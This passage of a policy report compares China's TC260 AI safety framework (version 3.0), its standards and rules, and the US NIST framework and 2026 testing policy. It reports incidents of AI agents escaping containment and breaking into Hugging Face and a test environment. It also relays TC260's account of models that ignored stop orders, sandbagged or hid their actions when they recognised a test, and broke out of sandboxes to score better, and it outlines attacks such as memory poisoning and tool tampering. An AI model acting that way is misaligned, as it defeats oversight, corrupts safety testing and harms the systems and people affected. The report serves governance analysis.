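In May 2026 the CAC and other regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, separate from the framework and from TC260's ethics guideline of the same month. Under the guidelines, The Straits Times reported, developers should become better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Geopolitechs interprets the text as a sign that regulators worried less about AI becoming "too smart" than about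 the effects on society once agents could act for themselves.

Two months later, agents from the American company OpenAI escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

In a similar incident in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) discusses such incidents alongside the warnings in version 3.0, and argues that Chinese and American companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing safety information.

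In July, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", repeating the wording of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

### What version 3.0 changed

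TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening ceremony of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, in eastern China. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as two of the bodies that worked on the framework under the CAC's guidance. The English half is about eighty pages long, compared with about thirty pages of English in version 1.0.

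All three versions follow the same basic sequence of risks, technical measures and governance measures. Several features of the 2026 version, including the principle on loss of control, first appeared in 2025.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Derivative risks added | Same three classes |
| Grading | Testing by risk level proposed, without defined levels | Three criteria and five levels | Same criteria, with more weight on matching measures to levels |
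| Loss of control | A single sentence about the future | A principle, circuit breakers and an appendix that puts human control first | A box on behaviour already reported in models |
| Agents and robots | No separate sections | No separate sections | A section on each, and an appendix on agents |
| Open models | Recommended | Dangers described | Compared with closed models; some uses prohibited |

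#### The warning about self-improvement

TC260 says in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also says AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which can then help to build something better still. According to TC260, people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control.

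This is a stronger claim than the scenario in version 2.0, which described a future leap that "cannot be excluded". The summary above Thorbecke's column says AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese text says the trend has already appeared. TC260 does not claim that people have lost control or predict when they might, and the preface gives no evidence for the trend.

In the principles, TC260 also calls for experts to work on shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. It lists "human survival and development" among the things that people should act promptly to protect, along with individual rights, the public interest and national security. The corresponding principle in version 1.0 listed only the last three.

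The fifth principle now begins with agents that behave uncontrollably, which TC260 names as a prominent risk. TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. This goal applies to AI development and use in general, whereas the advice on human control in version 1.0 was for users in key sectors.

#### Models that act against instructions

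Among the risks that come from models themselves, TC260 lists behaviour that departs from what people expect. In order to complete a task, a model might break rules, obtain access or resources without permission, or deceive the people who are testing it. A box beside the entry describes three kinds of behaviour from industry reports, without naming any company or model:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop.
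- Some recognised that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some left an isolated test environment and broke into real systems outside it, in order to get a better score.

In version 1.0, TC260 put uncontrollable AI last among the ethical risks. In version 3.0, it lists unexpected behaviour in the first group of inherent risks, alongside hallucination and other ordinary defects of a model. TC260 still lists the risk that AI could escape human control altogether among the derivative risks, so it distinguishes behaviour that companies have reported from a larger disaster that has not happened.

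TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust. Unreliable results are a problem for the framework itself, which depends heavily on testing. If a model can hide its abilities during a test, a good result may show only that the model recognised the test. Refusal to shut down is a similar problem for the "one-click control" of version 2.0, which has to work even when the model acts to prevent it.

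#### Agents and robots

TC260 gives agents their own section for the first time and divides their risks into four kinds. A hypothetical travel agent, an AI system that books business trips with a company's payment card, could run into all of them:

- **Identity and permissions.** The company gives the agent access to every staff file when it needs only the calendars, and someone who steals its login can read the salaries.
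- **Reasoning and planning.** A manager asks for the cheapest possible trip, and the agent cancels an important meeting in order to catch a cheaper flight.
- **Use of tools.** An attacker tampers with a hotel-booking service, and the agent trusts the false information that comes back.
- **Memory.** Someone plants a false account number in the agent's stored notes, and it sends payments there for months.

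A chatbot can make some of the same mistakes, but a person usually reads its answer before anything happens, whereas the travel agent has already spent the money by the time a person checks.

The next section is about embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Poor light or deliberate interference can mislead its sensors. A hallucination that would produce a false sentence in a chatbot could make a surgical robot injure a patient. Care robots can encourage emotional dependence, and after an accident it may be unclear who is responsible. TC260 warns that when many machines work together, as in an automated warehouse, a fault in one can spread through the group.

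Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, regards the two new sections as a structural change in governance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says that the internet mostly carried information from the real world into a virtual one, whereas agents now act in the virtual world and affect the real one.

#### Cyberattacks without an attacker

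Version 1.0 had a single entry on cyberattacks, but TC260 has since given them a section that separates three problems. People with little technical skill can launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known examples may fail against attacks that adapt. And an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to, because doing so would help it finish the task.

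The last of these is the hardest for the older measures to address. Tracing and restricting users, as TC260 recommended in version 1.0, makes sense when a criminal is giving the instructions. Here the user may have asked for something harmless, so checking users would not reveal the danger, and the company has to restrict and monitor the agent. In a second box, TC260 says that when the limits on a model's behaviour, its isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments.

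### Sandboxes, testing and the agent appendix

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually on a limited scale and with some freedom to make mistakes. (The isolated environments that models have escaped from are also called sandboxes, but those are technical barriers.) TC260 mentions regulatory sandboxes in its first principle, as a way to leave room for new technology while keeping the risks manageable, and gives them their own section among the governance measures.

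A hospital that wanted to try an AI agent for scheduling operations might test it in a sandbox limited to one department for a few months, with a member of staff approving each change. The regulator would learn how the agent fails before other hospitals bought it. Sandboxes are less suited to risks that are hard to contain, because a trial with a few users does not limit the harm if the agent can reach outside networks.

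Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster CNR that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should re-examine some of them, with tests that change as the technology does. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails. Wang also wanted better coordination where AI safety overlaps with data security and personal information.

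The lengths of the appendices give some idea of TC260's priorities. In the Chinese text, the grading principles take up three pages, the risk management framework for agents nine, and the principles for trustworthy AI two.

### Safety without a slowdown

Version 3.0 creates no legal duties, but companies may find it risky to ignore. Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, but gives no example of a regulator that has done so. Wen also thinks companies that follow it will win users' trust more easily.

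The government's wider position limits what the framework is likely to lead to. In September 2026, the month of its release, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Later that month Xi visited Washington and repeated that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold talks on very advanced AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House, but neither agreed to slow down.

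TC260's text is consistent with this position. It describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and none of its five principles calls for developers to pause. The Straits Times adds that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, although Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from outside bodies.

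## How China turns its framework into standards and rules

TC260's framework is voluntary, but one of its first recommendations became mandatory for companies in China within a year. The organisations that write the framework also write technical standards, and the CAC, which guides them, issues regulations.

### The organisations behind the framework

TC260 formally belongs to China's national standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer treat it as a body under the CAC in practice. They treat the national computer emergency response centre, which released version 2.0 of the framework jointly with TC260, the same way. They describe the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The same officials can therefore influence the voluntary advice, the standard that follows it and the regulation that gives the standard legal force.

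Companies and public institutions help with drafting. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI applications securely, lists the emergency centre, a CAC data centre, two state-owned banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant among its drafters. In spring 2026 TC260 also set up a working group on AI security, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Members therefore have a say in requirements they will later have to meet.

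### From advice to obligation

TC260 and the CAC can turn a recommendation into several kinds of document:

| Document | Must companies follow it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice guide | No | Draft guide for healthcare, June 2026 |
| Technical document | No, but TC260 may later turn it into a national standard | Drafts for six sectors, July 2026 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Not in itself | Draft grading standard, July 2026 |
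| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Yes | Labelling standard, in force since September 2025 |
| CAC regulation | Yes | Labelling measures, in force since September 2025 |

The table's distinction between recommended and mandatory standards is less firm in practice. China Briefing, published by the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, notes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with a binding law. If a company leaked customer data, for example, an investigator could compare its precautions with the relevant standard. State-owned enterprises may also ask suppliers to meet a standard before any law requires it.

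Some of the guides are close to professional rules. For example, the healthcare draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

### Labelling AI-generated content

Labelling of AI output went through the whole process, from framework to standards and rules. In September 2024, TC260 proposed in version 1.0 of the framework that AI output should carry labels. The CAC published draft rules five days later, too soon for the framework to have prompted them, so officials had probably prepared the two together. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, already required some labels.

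The CAC and three other government bodies issued the final labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the format of the labels and took effect the same day. *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, lists it with three recommended standards for generative AI that also took effect in 2025.

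The rules require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, including the name or code of the company that provided the AI service and a reference number for the content.

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a video of a flood and posts it on a social network:

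1. The app's provider puts a visible notice on the opening frame and writes the implicit label into the file.
2. The person who posts the video declares that AI made it.
3. The social network checks the metadata. If it finds an implicit label, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated.
4. If the metadata contains no label but the person has declared the video, the network tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no declaration either, but the network detects signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content.

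The standard adds detail that regulations usually leave out. For instance, the height of the text in a picture's label must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shortest side.

A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. They leave penalties to existing laws.

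These labelling rules work best for people who use a mainstream Chinese app and have no reason to hide their use of AI. Someone who wants to deceive others can run an open-weight model themselves, which need not add a label, or record a labelled video from a screen, which loses the metadata. Identifying the content then depends on how well the social network's own detector works.

### The standards system and the grading standard

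In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards that would put the framework into practice. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* explains that an annex links the planned standards to the risk groups in version 1.0. By then, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three guidelines. It was working on eight more documents, only one of which was a mandatory standard.

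The consultation closed on 21 February 2025. In June 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* still showed no final version. Work on individual standards has continued despite the delay. The new working group discussed the overall plan again at its first meeting in spring 2026, along with eight new projects for the year.

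The grading standard is further along. TC260 invited organisations to help write it ten days after releasing version 2.0, and published a draft on 15 July 2026. China Briefing reports that the draft has two steps. A company first classifies its application by where it is used, what task it performs, and how capable and independent it is. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and assigns one of five levels.

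The whole application takes the highest risk level found in any of its uses. A hospital chatbot that posed a low risk when giving directions to a ward but a major risk when suggesting drug doses would count as major-risk. The hospital could lower the level by removing the advice on doses, which is easier before launch than afterwards. Companies would also have to reassess each application as it changed.

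The draft replaces one of version 2.0's classification criteria, the scale of use, with the type of task. This partly avoids the problem of whether to count users or the people a failure would affect, though a company still has to consider those people when it estimates severity. The draft covers only AI applications, so it does not solve the problem of models still in development.

Companies may have until 13 September 2027 to comment. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give that deadline, and Digital Policy Alert listed the draft as still in consultation in August 2026. The year could be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly sixty days after publication.

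Standards for particular sectors are following. In July 2026 the working group voted to move six technical documents to public comment, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). They cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. TC260 called for this adaptation by sector in version 2.0, though it is coordinating the work instead of leaving it entirely to each industry's regulator.

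### Agents and companion AI

Work on a standard sometimes starts before the framework has a section on the topic. By April 2026, the CAC had proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, with the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile leading the drafting, but TC260 did not give agents their own section until version 3.0 of the framework in September. SESEC reports that the standard covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices as well as in the cloud. It includes requirements for permissions, activity logs, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown.

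Some participants objected to making the standard mandatory, arguing that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature and binding rules this early could hold back innovation. The first objection is the most serious, because a company has to know whether its product is an agent before it can comply. The others apply less to basic safeguards such as logs and an off switch, which an agent would need however the technology developed. The working group was still discussing the standard in July.

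China issued rules for companion AI, which imitates a human personality and may form an emotional bond with its user, before the matching standard was ready. The CAC published draft measures in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. TC260 is now revising a mandatory standard to match the measures, and the leaders of its working group expect to publish it in April 2027. Participants have debated how to prevent over-reliance, protect children and let users delete what a companion remembers about them. Until the standard is published, companies have binding duties but no agreed technical method for meeting all of them.

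### Binding rules and the planned AI law

China has issued binding rules for one type of AI after another since 2021, starting with the algorithms that recommend content. The main ones that now apply alongside the framework are:

- **The generative AI measures of 2023.** They make companies responsible for the content that their public services generate. By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, according to China Briefing.
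- **The Personal Information Protection Law.** A company that mishandles personal data can face a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.
- **The amended Cybersecurity Law.** The amendments increased penalties for offences involving data handling, prohibited content and transfers of data abroad.
- **The labelling measures of 2025 and the companion AI measures of 2026.**

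The generative AI measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They therefore do not cover internal testing, during which a model might break into outside systems, one of the behaviours that TC260 describes in version 3.0. General laws against hacking still cover such an attack, but they do not specify how the developer should have tested the model.

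China has no single national law on AI. The government dropped a comprehensive law from its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose to continue with pilots, standards and narrower rules. But in March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

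Wang gave no date, and the planning agency does not pass laws. But a comprehensive law could change the framework's position considerably if it referred to the risk levels or required companies to follow particular standards.

Regulators could give the framework some force before then. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who expects them to use version 3.0 as a benchmark, called it a "ruler" for measuring companies in an interview for CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It would be an imprecise measure. An inspector can check a label against the 5 percent rule, but much of the framework is general advice about which a company and an inspector could reasonably disagree. The standards are better suited to measuring companies, and regulators already use them that way.

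### Diplomacy or a domestic plan

Analysts disagree about whether TC260 writes the framework mainly for foreign governments or for Chinese officials and companies. The framework is a better guide to the rules that will follow if it is written for the domestic audience, since a version written for foreigners would show how China wants to appear.

Good evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 ties the framework to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, publishes each version in English and calls for countries to share information about threats. China also promotes its standards abroad. Officials announced in November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). However, 49 of these are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, so the total is a poor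 measure of China's influence on safety.

Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that the framework was mainly domestic. They added that China used that year's United Nations meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. They thought the framework let China lead by example abroad but was not a step toward any particular international agreement.

Events since then support their conclusion. The draft grading standard and the six sector documents are addressed to companies and public bodies operating in China, and the government would have had little reason to produce them if it wanted only a diplomatic text. The English versions are still useful within China, because foreign companies that sell AI there have to follow the resulting rules too.

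China has separate channels for talking to foreigners about extreme risks. The best known is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main job is to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

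Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Foreign institutes can therefore discuss loss of control with CnAISDA's experts, but the experts cannot commit Chinese regulators to anything.

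Chinese organisations also work with foreign experts on joint reports. Contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several foreign institutions worked on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 World Internet Conference study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). The study assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from the most advanced AI. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. TC260's first framework was also vague about such reporting.

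### The *Qiushi* essay

The clearest recent statement on extreme risk appeared in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical problems of global AI governance, 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

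According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development. It adds that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

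The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, much of which is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and export controls. 青原 recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Working together on these might build trust, but it would not help anyone stop a model that had escaped human control.

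The idea had already appeared on the journal's website. In July, 钟言 (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, and partly blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety. The November essay warns about AI in general, which is harder for Chinese developers to dismiss as somebody else's problem.

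Both texts call for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response in almost the same words as version 3.0. According to Xinhua, the new framework also follows the principle of strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable, which is one of four points Xi made at the Shanghai conference in July. The shared wording suggests that TC260's warnings about loss of control follow the leadership's position and are not only the technical committee's own concern. The wording does not show that officials have agreed on what developers must do about the risk.

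## The United States and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The main American framework is older than China's and has a narrower purpose. In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write the framework, which NIST published in January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a manual for organisations that build, buy or use AI and, unlike TC260's text, doesn't cover foreign policy. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* website, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations.

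NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has no power to regulate companies, so the framework is voluntary. The United States had no comprehensive AI statute as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Federal agencies apply older laws in their fields, and the states set many of the binding rules.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST wants organisations to produce "trustworthy" AI, which it defines by seven characteristics:

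- **Valid and reliable.** The system does what its makers intended, and keeps doing it.
- **Safe.** It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient.** It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People can get information about the system, and somebody answers for its results.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can find out how the system reached a result and what the result means.
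- **Privacy-enhanced.** It protects personal information and people's control over it.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** Its makers look for discrimination and reduce it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't work can't be trustworthy in other ways. These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when there is little data, and the lost accuracy may affect some groups more than others. NIST says that analysis can measure such a trade-off, but that how to resolve it depends on what people value.

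### A hiring tool and the four functions

The framework's practical advice has four "functions", Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides these into 72 short descriptions of what an organisation should have in place. An organisation can choose the ones that suit it and work through most of them in any order, though NIST expects Govern to come first and continue throughout.

NIST mentions that the framework could be adapted for uses such as hiring. For example, a supermarket chain might want to buy a tool that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview.

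Under Govern, the chain decides who is responsible before it buys anything. A senior executive takes responsibility for the decision (Govern 2.3), and the chain adds the tool to its list of all the AI systems it uses (Govern 1.6). It also plans for a supplier failure (Govern 6.2), perhaps by keeping enough recruiters to read applications by hand for a few weeks.

In the Map function, the chain works to understand the tool and its setting. It writes down what the tool is for and which employment laws apply (Map 1.1), what the tool can't judge (2.2), and how recruiters will oversee it (3.5). It also estimates how likely and how serious each effect on applicants would be (5.1). It might learn that the supplier trained the tool on office workers' applications, which are weak evidence of who would be good at stocking shelves. NIST expects the chain to first decide here whether to go ahead.

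If the chain continues, it tests the tool under Measure, checking whether high scorers turn out to be good employees (Measure 2.5), whether applicants' data is protected (2.10) and whether the results are fair across groups (2.11). Suppose the tool recommends 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women for interviews, so that the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. NIST doesn't say whether that is acceptable, but the chain could use the "four-fifths rule" from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, under which a ratio below 80 percent is a warning sign. People who did not build the tool should take part in the tests (1.3), and rejected applicants should have a way to appeal (3.3).

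Manage covers what the chain does with the results. The chain can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk (Manage 1.3). A question about employment gaps lowers the scores of people who took time off to raise children, so the chain might ask the supplier to remove it, and then repeat the test. The chain should also compare the tool with options that don't use AI (2.1), such as a short structured interview. If it goes ahead, it monitors the scores (4.1), keeps a way to switch the tool off (2.4), and tells the people affected when something goes wrong (4.3).

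The chain would have far better records than most software buyers. But it could follow every step of the framework and still launch a tool that recommends women at 70 percent of the rate for men, provided it had recorded the risk and decided to accept it. Discrimination law might prevent the launch.

### Why there is no risk threshold

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. It explains that tolerable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law, and changes over time. The framework covers every industry, and no single error rate would suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. NIST tells organisations to use any limit that a law or professional body has already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves if there is none.

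Some of the framework's advice is circular because companies set their own risk tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, a company should show that a system's remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance, but it could raise the tolerance if the system failed.

NIST comes closest to setting a limit in its passage on unacceptable risk, which says that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This applies if severe harm is happening, serious harm is imminent or "catastrophic risks are present". The passage is stronger than anything in TC260's first framework, but NIST gives no test for a catastrophic risk and leaves the judgement to the organisation.

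### The 2024 profile for generative AI

NIST wrote most of the framework before ChatGPT made generative AI popular. In July 2024 it added a "profile" for generative AI, with about 200 suggested actions. A profile adapts the framework to one technology or use. The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's twelve risks. Several concern what a model produces: hallucination (which NIST calls confabulation), violent or hateful content, obscene content, harmful bias, and threats to "information integrity", such as disinformation. The others are weapons information, information security, privacy, intellectual property, environmental impact, people's over-reliance on AI, and flaws in components from other companies.

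NIST was concerned that a model could help people without scientific training find and combine information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is often already public. In 2024 it was cautious about how much this mattered. It cited research in which models gave little more help than a search engine, and noted that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It also said that specialised AI tools for designing molecules might help an attacker more than a chatbot does.

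The profile's entry on information security covers attackers who use a model to find and exploit software flaws, and attackers who target the model itself, for example through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. This was a reasonable account of the problem in 2024, but it fits less well with what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them.

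NIST suggests that developers prepare a test plan before they build a highly capable model, then check periodically whether the model could help with such weapons or with cyberattacks. It also suggests that they have a plan for halting development if the risk becomes unacceptable. As in the main framework, NIST lets developers decide which test result should trigger the halt.

### The Action Plan and the unfinished revision

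The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and published an AI Action Plan that July. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, mostly about faster innovation, new data centres and exports. One is that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Taken literally, this would change little in the main text of the 2023 framework, which does not name misinformation or climate change. It would affect Govern 3, which prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and some descriptions of who should take part in an assessment. A broader revision could also remove Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, or weaken Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. The generative AI profile could change more, because information integrity and environmental impact are two of the twelve risks it covers.

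NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. The compliance guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the four functions and the bias measure were still in place. Another guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, found no draft of a new version by April. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as "in progress". TC260 published two new versions of its framework between the release of the Action Plan and the end of September 2026.

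In January 2025, NIST (2025) directed readers to a State Department guide on AI and human rights, but by June 2026 its main page on the framework no longer mentioned the guide. NIST has also started new profiles. It published a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, and in April 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced one for operators of critical infrastructure. Both subjects suit an administration that is more interested in security than in social harms.

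### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assessed foreign models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite its work as part of the evidence that leading Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026.

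In February 2026 CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls the first US government programme aimed specifically at making agents secure and able to work with one another. This is useful work that the 2023 framework does not do. Under Manage 2.4, for instance, a company should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but engineers need a technical standard for how one company's agent proves its identity to another's, or how to withdraw its permissions. The initiative is working towards voluntary standards, whereas China has proposed a mandatory standard on agents.

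According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, one CAISI director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been running the centre. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

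The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". His preferred term is "super intelligence". The order changes the vocabulary and does not mean that officials have concluded that AI is superintelligent in the researchers' sense of far exceeding human abilities.

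Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Publishing the centre's reports would help outsiders judge between these views, because they can't tell whether anyone has altered a report they haven't seen.

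### Voluntary testing in 2026

The White House has meanwhile built a separate system for the most advanced models. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August. On 3 August officials announced that they had finished a voluntary framework for testing these models. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the framework covers models' hacking abilities and came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

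Officials did not release the framework's text. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that they had also not disclosed what the tests measure or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Keeping some details of a hacking test private makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass it and a criminal could learn from it. Those reasons apply much less to basic facts such as which models the framework covers and what happens after a bad result.

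In the autumn, on the day of the "super intelligence" order, the White House presented an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). That month, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

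American policy on the most advanced models therefore no longer depends much on the NIST framework. NIST offers companies free advice on managing the risks of a hiring tool, but there is no comparable public document on how the government judges whether a new model is too good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential results entirely on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence.

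### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A NIST framework can become binding on some organisations while remaining voluntary for others. NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, but a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity builds on that framework. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the profile as voluntary "for most organizations".

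American courts and regulators can also use such guidance to judge whether a company was careful, much as Chinese regulators use recommended standards. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), Crowell, another law firm, predicts that the profile could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The prediction is plausible, though law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients to prepare for this.

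#### Texas and Colorado

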